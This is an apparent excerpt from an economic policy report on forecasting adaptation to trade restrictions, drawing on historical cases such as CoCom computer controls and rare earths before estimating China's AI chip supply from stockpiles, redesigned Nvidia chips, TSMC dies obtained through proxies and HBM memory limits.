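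Growth figures alone can't show whether the low forecast was right, because it predicted a loss relative to a Germany that kept its Russian gas. They do make a loss of 12 percent very hard to believe, since the economy would have had to grow by about 12 percent with that gas, but they aren't enough to distinguish a loss of 1 percent from one of 3. The original forecast also concerned an immediate stop, whereas Germany had until the end of August to fill its storage. Moll and colleagues calculate that a stop on 1 April would have deprived Germany of 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas. Germany ended the winter with 160 terawatt-hours in storage, so it would still have had about 60, a quarter of capacity, if consumption and other imports had been the same. Mild weather accounted for less than 13 percent of the gas saved in 2022.

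The forecast's critics have a stronger case on method. Geerolf (2023), in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo*, argues that the approach was biased towards finding small effects. In a comment published with the 2023 review, the economist James Hamilton points out that the simple production function rules out a recession because it assumes all labour and capital stay in use. Moll and colleagues, two of whom had helped make the forecast, concede in the review that its biggest gap was probably leaving out the effects of lower consumer spending. The forecasters had allowed for these effects by rounding their largest result up from 2.3 to 3 percent. They also expected power stations to cut their gas use by 45 percent, but the actual cut was 2 percent because French reactors were out of service and a drought had reduced hydropower.

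Bachmann and colleagues' formula for the loss from a supply cut would be useful in other forecasts. The proportional loss is roughly the average of the input's share of spending before and after the shock, multiplied by the fall in supply (in logarithms). They assumed that a 30 percent cut would raise the share of gas in German spending from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, and the share did roughly quadruple. The average is 3 percent and the logarithm of 0.7 is −0.36, so the loss is about 1 percent. For the same cut to cause a 12 percent loss under this formula, gas would have to make up about two-thirds of all spending after the shock. Anyone predicting such a loss must therefore be relying on something the formula omits, such as a collapse in demand. Price data appear long before output statistics, so they give an early indication of how hard an input is to replace.

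### Innovation under blockade

Given a few years, firms can also change the technology itself. Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) studies cotton spinning in France during the Napoleonic Wars, when the blockade kept out much of Britain's cheaper machine-spun yarn. Trade continued by longer routes through northern and southern Europe, which raised the cost of British goods far more in northern France than in the south. Juhász found that departments whose effective distance from London grew more, and which were therefore more protected, built more mechanised spinning capacity. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the increase in trade costs added about as much capacity per person as the average department had at the end of the blockade. The more protected departments also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth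 century.

The effect is very large, but the technology that spread across France already existed and manufacturers could copy it. US chip controls likewise protect Chinese chipmakers from competition with Nvidia in their home market. But the United States also restricts the machines for making advanced chips, so a forecast based on the French result would probably overestimate how fast Chinese production will grow.

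Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) studies the opposite case, in which manufacturers lost an input rather than a competitor. Before the American Civil War, the southern states supplied more than three-quarters of Britain's cotton. Confederate leaders expected that losing it would force Britain to intervene on their side. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres. Hanlon sorted British patents by type of machine and found a surge in those that dealt with these faults, such as gins for removing seeds and machines for opening and cleaning the fibre. As Indian cotton became relatively plentiful, its price first fell relative to American cotton. The price ratio then returned to its pre-war level even though the relative supply of Indian cotton was still higher than before, evidently because the new machines had made Indian cotton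 more valuable to the mills.

So inventors worked on the available substitute rather than on using American cotton more efficiently. Their success did not prevent hardship in Lancashire. British cotton imports in 1862 were less than half those of 1860, and by the end of the year about half a million people in the cotton districts were living on relief. A forecaster who relied on patent counts would have badly misjudged the offset share that year.

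### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and the five powers were to build none for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty's sponsors hoped to end an expensive naval race.

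Battleship building nearly stopped, but navies moved money and shipyards into types of ship that the treaty restricted less. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. Within about two years Britain and Japan were laying down cruisers at or near that size, so what the drafters had meant as a maximum became a standard design. The treaty also let navies convert some unfinished battlecruisers and battleships into aircraft carriers. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* were all converted this way and entered service in 1927 and 1928.

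The negotiators foresaw the cruiser problem. The American opening proposal would have capped the total tonnage of smaller warships, but France rejected the limits on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the ships it would need to hunt them. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, and a treaty capped their total tonnage in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system. Whether adaptation defeated the 1922 treaty depends on which outcome is measured. The treaty saved a great deal of money on battleships for over a decade, but aircraft carriers proved far more important than battleships in the Pacific war.

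### Which cases people remember

Historians and economists write about surprising recoveries, so the cases that come readily to mind make adaptation seem to succeed more often than it does. Most people who know about Germany's nitrate shortage in the First World War know about it because of the Haber-Bosch process, which helped Germany replace imported nitrates. If Germany had run out of explosives in 1915, the shortage would be remembered as one more cause of its defeat.

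This selection bias is easy to underestimate. Suppose that targets recover most of their loss in 20 of 100 restrictions, and that three-quarters of these recoveries become well-known cases but only a tenth of the 80 failures do. A forecaster reading the literature will find 15 recoveries and eight failures and conclude that adaptation succeeds 65 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent. The same problem affects cases closer to AI chips, such as controls on computers, satellites and rare earths.

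One remedy is to use a list of cases drawn up before the results were known, such as the target list in the 1943 bombing plan. Of its six target groups, bearings and aircraft recovered, while fuel collapsed. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that synthetic rubber production had fallen to a sixth of its peak by the end of 1944, mainly because the rubber plants depended on the fuel plants. Truck production also fell steeply late that year. The attacks on submarine bases and yards accomplished little, partly because the bombs could not get through 12 feet of concrete, so they provide no evidence about replacement. That leaves two recoveries in five, a lower rate than the bearings case alone would suggest.

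Datasets on economic sanctions apply the same remedy to many more cases. The best known, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case is a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. The third edition (2007) has 70 successes in 204 cases, or 34 percent. The rate is 51 percent for sanctions that sought a modest change of policy and 31 percent (nine of 29) for those meant to weaken a country's military, the category nearest to chip controls.

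These scores depend on judgement, and other scholars have scored the cases differently. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that force had decided the outcome in 18, that the target had not conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes and that three were impossible to determine. That lowers the success rate from 35 percent to 4. Elliott replied that Pape was testing whether sanctions could replace force, while the dataset measures whether they helped. Because the two rates measure different things, a forecaster who uses either should also use its definition of success.

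The datasets also have selection bias. A state that expects sanctions to hurt may give in when another government threatens them, so the sanctions are never imposed. The remaining cases involve unusually stubborn or well-prepared targets. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi therefore included threats as well as sanctions in their TIES dataset, which covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Their success rate depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success.

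None of these rates is an offset share. The Confederacy failed completely to coerce Britain, yet British mills lost more than half their cotton in 1862, so the political failure did not mean that Britain had adapted successfully. The datasets are still useful because they list forgotten cases as well as well-known ones. To estimate offset shares, a forecaster could draw cases from them at random, look up the restricted goods in trade and production records, and measure how much supply the target had regained after one, three and five years.

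## Past controls on computers and other technologies as comparison cases

The closest precedent for the AI chip controls is Western controls on computers, which began soon after the Second World War and outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1995 three researchers forecast, with numbers and dates, how fast computers would move beyond what the controls could restrict. Few other restrictions have a forecast of adaptation that can still be checked.

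### CoCom and the performance thresholds

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, added their own agreement in 1984. CoCom broke up in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide on its own exports.

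At first, the American and Japanese governments simply listed the ten or so fastest machines. From 1991 they used a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed calculated from a computer's hardware. The US threshold for countries such as China and Russia then rose again and again:

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
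| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 and 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, more than doubling each year on average. A 1993 forecast of the rule's effects that assumed the limit would stay at 195 MTOPS would soon have been outdated.

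### The 1995 forecast

In *Building on the Basics*, a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments to help them choose a new threshold, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) reasoned that a sensible threshold has to lie between two computing speeds. The lower bound is the speed below which governments cannot stop determined buyers from getting the machines. The upper bound is the speed at which important military uses begin. The lower bound is in effect a forecast of adaptation, and they built it in four steps.

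1. They listed the features that make a computer hard to control. Small machines are easy to move, and a manufacturer that sells through dealers may not know who ends up with them. Cheap machines sell in large numbers. Companies' estimates of how many units they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

2. They looked for the fastest computers with these features, and settled on machines such as Silicon Graphics' Challenge series. In 1994 a PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. The owner could add processors without the manufacturer's help, so a buyer could order a small machine legally and turn it into a restricted one.

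3. They assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once many are in use and a second-hand market exists. The bound for 1997 therefore depended on machines that were already coming onto the market in 1995.

4. They compared these machines with the best that Russia, China and India could build, and took the faster of the two. By 1995 the Western machines were ahead.

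The lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, and it was expected to pass 16,000 before 2000. Military uses clustered at around 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. A threshold just under 7,000 would protect most of those uses, but only until about 1997, when the lower bound would exceed it.

Using the two-year delay is clever because it replaces a guess about future technology with a fact about current products. But the length of the delay is uncertain. Goodman and colleagues noted that some workstations reach 70 to 90 percent of their lifetime sales within two years, so the true delay might be only one year. In that case, they expected thresholds between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to become increasingly obsolete during 1996, though a threshold of 7,000 would probably last until early 1997.

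### How the forecast turned out

Officials declared the forecast a success in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Advances in Computer Technology Make Export Controls More Difficult* (1998). They described it as a prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The researchers' figure for that year was almost four times as high, so the officials' threshold was much easier to meet.

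In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected that the researchers had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had never said what cost of tracking them would be too high. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a restricted country had illegally upgraded an exported computer, and they offered none. It also found that foreign manufacturers sold few fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. But some American machines got past the controls. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 or 17 IBM computers (accounts differ), and a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military institute in 1997.

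This evidence doesn't settle whether the forecast was right. A few diverted machines don't show that controls had failed at 7,600 MTOPS. Owners could add processors without anyone noticing, so the lack of known upgrades doesn't prove that the controls were working. The rising threshold can't confirm the forecast either, because officials had used the forecast to set it. The researchers could have avoided the problem by predicting something measurable, such as the price a restricted buyer would pay for a machine of a given speed.

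Goodman and colleagues probably made their largest error by deliberately excluding clusters of ordinary workstations from the lower bound. Engineers were learning to build these clusters, and nobody could control the parts. Goodman and colleagues excluded them because the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange data. The exclusion was reasonable in 1995, and they did warn that networked computers needed more study.

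By 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, more than four times the 16,000 in the forecast. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) therefore judged the system of controlling individual machines ineffective. Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running them was harder and took a lot of manual work. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) had already concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. In 2002 government departments still disagreed about whether a cluster was a real substitute for a single powerful computer. AI developers already train their models on clusters, so unsuitable software is hardly an obstacle for them,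 but slow connections between machines still are.

Forecasts can also overestimate adaptation. In December 2001 the Bush administration justified the 190,000 threshold by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that in May only Unisys was making them, and several of the others had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the threshold raised and so had an interest in calling American exports easy to replace. German manufacturers who wanted to keep Russian gas had the opposite interest, in calling it irreplaceable.

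### Soviet and Indian computers

The Soviet Union had four decades to replace Western computers but never did. Its engineers knew their processors were weak and tried to compensate by combining several in one machine. The fastest computer they put into series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million floating-point operations a second, while the American Cray-1 had a peak of 160 million in 1976. Goodman and colleagues describe a Soviet industry that tried many designs but produced few machines its customers could use.

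Goodman and colleagues consider the Cold War controls very effective, with few known cases of covert purchase. But Soviet industry also lagged in goods that nobody restricted, such as cars, so part of the gap in restricted goods would have existed without CoCom. An offset share calculated from the whole gap would therefore be too low.

India did much better than China despite having a weaker chip industry. In 1986 it bought a Cray supercomputer for its weather service, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers began serious work on their own parallel computers in the late 1980s, and in 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, with a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its state tests the same year, reached 400 million. The Param used Intel processors and British processors called transputers, both of which India could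 buy. Within a few years, more than 30 Param systems were installed in India and abroad.

The restriction on finished supercomputers still let India buy the chips, which were the hardest component to make. The current US controls also cover chips, so the Indian case is a poor guide to how fast China can replace Nvidia's. It may be a fair guide to how fast Chinese companies can build servers around chips they already have.

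### Satellites

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its munitions list, after an inquiry into help that American companies had given China's rocket programme. A foreign satellite containing American parts then needed US permission, which was effectively unobtainable, to fly on a Chinese rocket. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by designing a satellite that it advertised as free of restricted American parts. Chinese rockets began launching such satellites in the mid-2000s, about six years after the rule changed. Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 percent before 1999 and 50 percent afterwards. A slump in orders makes it hard to say how much of this fall the rule caused.

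The European satellites relied on American parts more than advertised. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay an $8 million penalty for exporting electronic parts without licences, including parts used in those satellites, and Thales Alenia Space dropped the product. A forecaster who had counted the satellites as complete replacements would have missed their dependence on American suppliers. The United States moved most commercial satellites off the munitions list in 2014 but kept the restrictions on China.

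### Rare earths

China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths in 2010, when it cut its export quotas by roughly 40 percent. During a dispute over a fishing boat that autumn, it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan, though scholars disagree about whether there was an official embargo. Prices rose many times over, then began collapsing in the second half of 2011.

In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), the political scientist Eugene Gholz concluded that China's leverage had faded quickly. Magnet makers learned to use smaller amounts of rare earths, and some customers found they didn't need such strong magnets. Smugglers and exporters who exploited loopholes kept material flowing out of China. New supply came from mines in Australia and California, which companies had started developing before the crisis. By 2018 China's share of rare earth mining had fallen to about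 70 percent.

This assessment is largely accurate for the years it covers, but some of the replacement supply did not last. Low prices helped to bankrupt Molycorp, the owner of the Californian mine, in 2015. China still refined about 90% of the world's rare earths, and when it began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. An offset share can fall again after a restriction ends if buyers return to the cheapest supplier.

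*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) uses patent, trade and productivity data to study China's restrictions on rare earths. It finds that they led to a surge of innovation outside China in industries that depend heavily on rare earths, and that those industries exported more. It also estimates that rare earths are hard to replace with other inputs. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, scarcity makes it profitable for inventors to get more out of the scarce input, but when it is far enough above one, they do better to improve the plentiful alternative, as British inventors did with Indian cotton in the 1860s. The same elasticity should partly determine whether AI developers respond to a chip shortage by saving compute or by improving inferior chips.

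### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for sales to South Korea of three materials that Samsung and SK Hynix needed to make chips and displays. One was hydrogen fluoride, which is used to etch and clean silicon. Korean companies already knew how to make less pure grades of it, and within about a year they were producing grades pure enough for chip factories. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2020.

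Photoresists are light-sensitive coatings used to transfer a circuit pattern onto a chip. Only a few companies, mostly Japanese, could make the photoresists needed for the most advanced chipmaking process, and Korean chipmakers continued to depend on those companies. They bought some photoresist from Belgium, but the supplier was a venture with a Japanese parent. Japan started granting export licences in August 2019, and the Korean factories never had to stop production.

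Much of the supply of advanced photoresists never disappeared, which limits what a forecaster can learn from this case. An offset share inferred from continued production would be near 100 percent, which would be too high. The fall in hydrogen fluoride imports is better evidence, because Korean buyers kept using the new suppliers even though they could get licences. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

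### Chinese jet engines

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that imitating advanced weapons has become much harder over the past century. Germany commissioned its first comparable battleship about three years after Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, because German shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. A modern fighter has far more parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge of how to make them work together is tacit. Engineers learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down, so a country can't get it from stolen blueprints.

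Fighter engines are their clearest example. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and small flaws in casting or cooling can destroy them. China began developing its WS-10 engine in the 1980s and could examine Russian engines it had bought. Yet its most advanced fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. J-20s with Chinese engines appeared only around 2021, more than 30 years after work on the WS-10 began.

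China was slow to replace foreign engines, but its failure was not permanent. In the meantime, Russian engines kept Chinese aircraft flying, and the offset share was much higher for the number of aircraft than for their performance. Chipmaking also relies on tacit knowledge, but chipmakers can test thousands of chips a day and learn from each batch, while engine makers have far fewer trials to learn from, so thirty years is probably too long an estimate for chips.

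### What suppliers lose

Most of these cases have no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of a restriction from other changes at the time. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva tried to isolate the effect of recent US controls in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. Using data on which companies sell to which, they compared the American suppliers of a Chinese company with similar American firms that did not supply it, before and after the US government put the company on its export blacklist.

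The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, even ones the government had not targeted. They did not replace these customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits and employment also declined.

The evidence on how far Chinese buyers replaced lost American supply is weaker. Crosignani and colleagues point to signs that these buyers turned to domestic suppliers and to foreign ones outside the United States, but their main comparison is between American firms, and it counts supplier relationships rather than quantities. A Chinese company that loses one American supplier and finds one at home might have replaced all of the lost supply or a tenth of it, so the study cannot show what share was replaced.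 It also provides evidence of over-compliance, which adds to the initial loss.

### From features to a starting range

The cases differ in a few features that a forecaster can look up or estimate soon after a new restriction. The table includes bearings in wartime Germany because that case shows the effect of stockpiles more clearly than any later one.

| Feature | Faster replacement | Slower replacement | Use in the estimate |
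|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Large: German ball bearings, 1943 | Small: carmakers' rare-earth magnets, 2025 | Count them once, not every year |
| Number of suppliers | Several possible: hydrogen fluoride | Very few: advanced photoresists | Count only what others can spare |
| Tacit knowledge | Little: Indian computers built from bought processors | Much: Chinese jet engines | Decides when domestic output starts |
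| State funding | Sustained: India's Param programme | Withdrawn: Russian supercomputers after 1991 | Raises the chance of new output, but rarely its speed |
| Movement of the frontier | Slow: rare earths | Fast: Soviet computers | Increases the loss each year |

A simple way to use the table is to add up what each source could supply by a given date, once with cautious figures and once with generous ones. Suppose a rule cuts off 100 units a year and the forecast covers two years, so the loss is 200 units. Buyers hold 30 units in stock. Other foreign suppliers can spare 10 to 25 units a year. A domestic factory will make nothing in the first year and 0 to 40 units in the second. Each of its units does 50 to 80 percent of the work of a foreign one.

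Cautious case: 30 + 20 + 0 = 50 units, or 25 percent of the loss.

Generous case: 30 + 50 + (40 × 0.8) = 112 units, or 56 percent.

If the restricted product also improves by half each year, the second year's lost purchases would have been worth 150 units, and the total loss rises to 250. The same replacements then offset only 20 to 45 percent of the loss. If the factory had depended on skills as hard to acquire as those behind jet engines, the forecaster should have left it out, and the upper figure would fall to 32 percent.

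This range is only a starting point, since it depends on rough guesses and leaves out any change in the rule itself. It is still worth checking against a case with a measured outcome. Germany replaced about 80 percent of its lost Russian gas because other exporters had gas to sell. A forecaster whose range goes above 80 percent in the first year should be able to name the suppliers who will provide the replacements.

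## Estimating stockpiles, redesigned chips and domestic production

Forecasters can also estimate the supply of AI chips by adding up what stockpiles, other suppliers and new factories could provide, but these sources become available at different speeds. Chinese buyers can rush to order chips in the weeks before a rule takes effect. Nvidia had redesigned chips on sale within six months of the first controls, while China's output of advanced memory will take years to grow large.

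### Buying before the deadline

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that period. Samsung had struggled to sell HBM to Western makers of AI chips, and press reports had warned of the rule for months. China obtained about 13 million stacks in total, including earlier purchases and stacks from other suppliers. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the total was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

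In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI calculates how much of this stockpile remained at the start of that year. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of chips survive packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

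Used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

Left: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 2.8 million / 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 chips.

Each stockpiled memory stack can be used only once, but a factory can use a chipmaking machine for years. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to customs data in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Most came from Japan, whose export controls began only in late July 2023, and the Netherlands, whose controls began that September. Forecasters should therefore count stockpiled machines as adding to output each year for as long as spare parts last.

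Customs data on shipments from the United States can understate American toolmakers' sales to China, because these companies also ship from factories in Southeast Asia. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that the three largest earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, far more than the US shipments would suggest.

Companies also stockpile in anticipation of rules that may never come. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on a US blacklist, but the United States had not listed it nine months into 2025. If a company can't find a replacement supply, a stockpile only postpones the loss. Huawei had about two years' supply of chips when US rules cut it off from foreign factories in 2020, yet its revenue fell by 28.5 percent in 2021. In early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year,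 compared with 240 million in 2019.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100, kept their computing power, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia sold about 29,000 A800s and 7,400 H800s in the first quarter of 2023. By the time the United States restricted these chips too, in October 2023, Chinese customers had bought about 121,000 A800s, by ChinaTalk's count, and nearly as many H800s. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 155,000 H100s.

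The US government noticed the problem long before it acted. The policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to Congress that former officials had told him it was clear internally by December 2022. Forecasting how much compute a redesigned chip will add therefore requires an estimate of how long the chip will stay legal, as well as knowledge of its specifications.

The 2023 rule limited computing power itself. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the computing power of its H200 but kept very fast memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Buyers paid over $80,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, while an H100 cost about $25,000. Measured by memory bandwidth instead, they paid about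 $10,000 per H100-equivalent. The tighter limit made training much more expensive but did little to stop Chinese companies from buying chips to run their models.

A sensible default forecast is that, within two or three quarters of any threshold-based rule, a supplier will be selling the strongest chip the rule allows. The chip's offset share will be highest for the kind of work that depends least on the restricted feature. The restricting state can still refuse to approve another redesigned chip, as President Trump did with the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

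### Huawei's dies from TSMC

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Huawei got around them through proxy fabrication, in which a restricted company uses an intermediary to have a foreign factory make its chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo. A wafer is a silicon disc that the factory cuts into individual processors, or dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies.

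These two figures are consistent. CSIS gives a price of $10,000 a wafer for comparable work at TSMC. At that price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, so each must have yielded 58 working dies. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, which implies that a little over 70 percent of them worked, a believable yield for TSMC.

The TSMC dies also make Huawei's sales a poor guide to what China can produce alone. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies. If 30 percent of chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.9 million dies, as many as it had obtained from TSMC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire raises the possibility that China's own factories made few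 or none of the dies, but Patel and colleagues think that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was already making them in large numbers.

The extra checks the United States imposed on chip factories in January 2025 make a repeat less likely. But Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to have TSMC make its server processors and networking chips, which would free more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

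### Two limits on domestic output

Once the foreign dies run out, Huawei depends on SMIC for processors. The number of working dies is the number of wafers, times the dies that fit on each, times the yield. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A works with probability

yield = e^(−A × D).

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 percent. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of only 12 percent for a die of 800 square millimetres. Applied to Huawei's AI chips, the same defect density gives:

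| Die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |

A wafer of the smaller dies yields about twice as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, even though the chip has less computing power than the 910C.

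Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 used about 9.4 million dies. At the yields in the table, making them would take about 16,000 wafers a month if all were the smaller type, or 56,000 if all were the larger. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so 9.4 million dies is high but not impossible.

Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, and whichever part runs out first sets the output:

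finished chips = smaller of (dies / 2, HBM stacks / 8) × packaging yield.

With a packaging yield of 70 percent, Grunewald's inputs give:

| Part | Supply | Chips it could fill | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 9.4 million | 4.7 million | 3.3 million |
| HBM, high figure | 7 million stacks | 875,000 | 612,500 |
| HBM, low figure | 2 million stacks | 250,000 | 175,000 |

The estimate is therefore about 600,000 chips or about 175,000, depending entirely on HBM supply. Even with 7 million stacks, die supply would affect the estimate only if it were less than a fifth of Grunewald's figure. A forecaster with limited time would improve the estimate more by researching memory and packaging than by researching SMIC's yields.

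Patel and colleagues expected Chinese factories to make the same number of stacks, two million, in 2026. They converted this to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips, a range that does not allow for packaging losses.

### Designing around the memory shortage

The formula wrongly assumes that every chip needs eight stacks of HBM. Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions, and one of them, the 950PR, probably uses no HBM. Its memory is slower, but Chinese factories can make it in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte of data. It keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

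Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by memory source:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | No HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Going by their specifications, these 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The split is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative. Huawei's chips probably fall further behind Nvidia's in actual use because their software is less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia's.

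Chinese HBM output should grow quickly. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Skipping either adjustment would overstate China's supply in a given year by including memory that arrives the following year.

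Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. It splits the gap into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

More memory closes most of the first gap, but the second gap widens because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Under generous assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

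### Forecasts and outcomes since 2022

US officials hoped the October 2022 rule would push Chinese chipmakers back to processes older than 14 nanometres (a smaller number means denser circuits). In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. According to CSIS, this should not have been a surprise. SMIC was already selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022. The United States had kept China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but TSMC had begun making 7-nanometre chips without them. A factory can also reuse most of its 14-nanometre equipment. SMIC still needed practice, but the rule did not stop it from practising on machines it already owned.

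CSIS calculated that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year if it devoted all of its planned 7-nanometre capacity to them. This was an estimate of capacity, based only on wafers and yield. It would have been far too high as a forecast because it left out memory.

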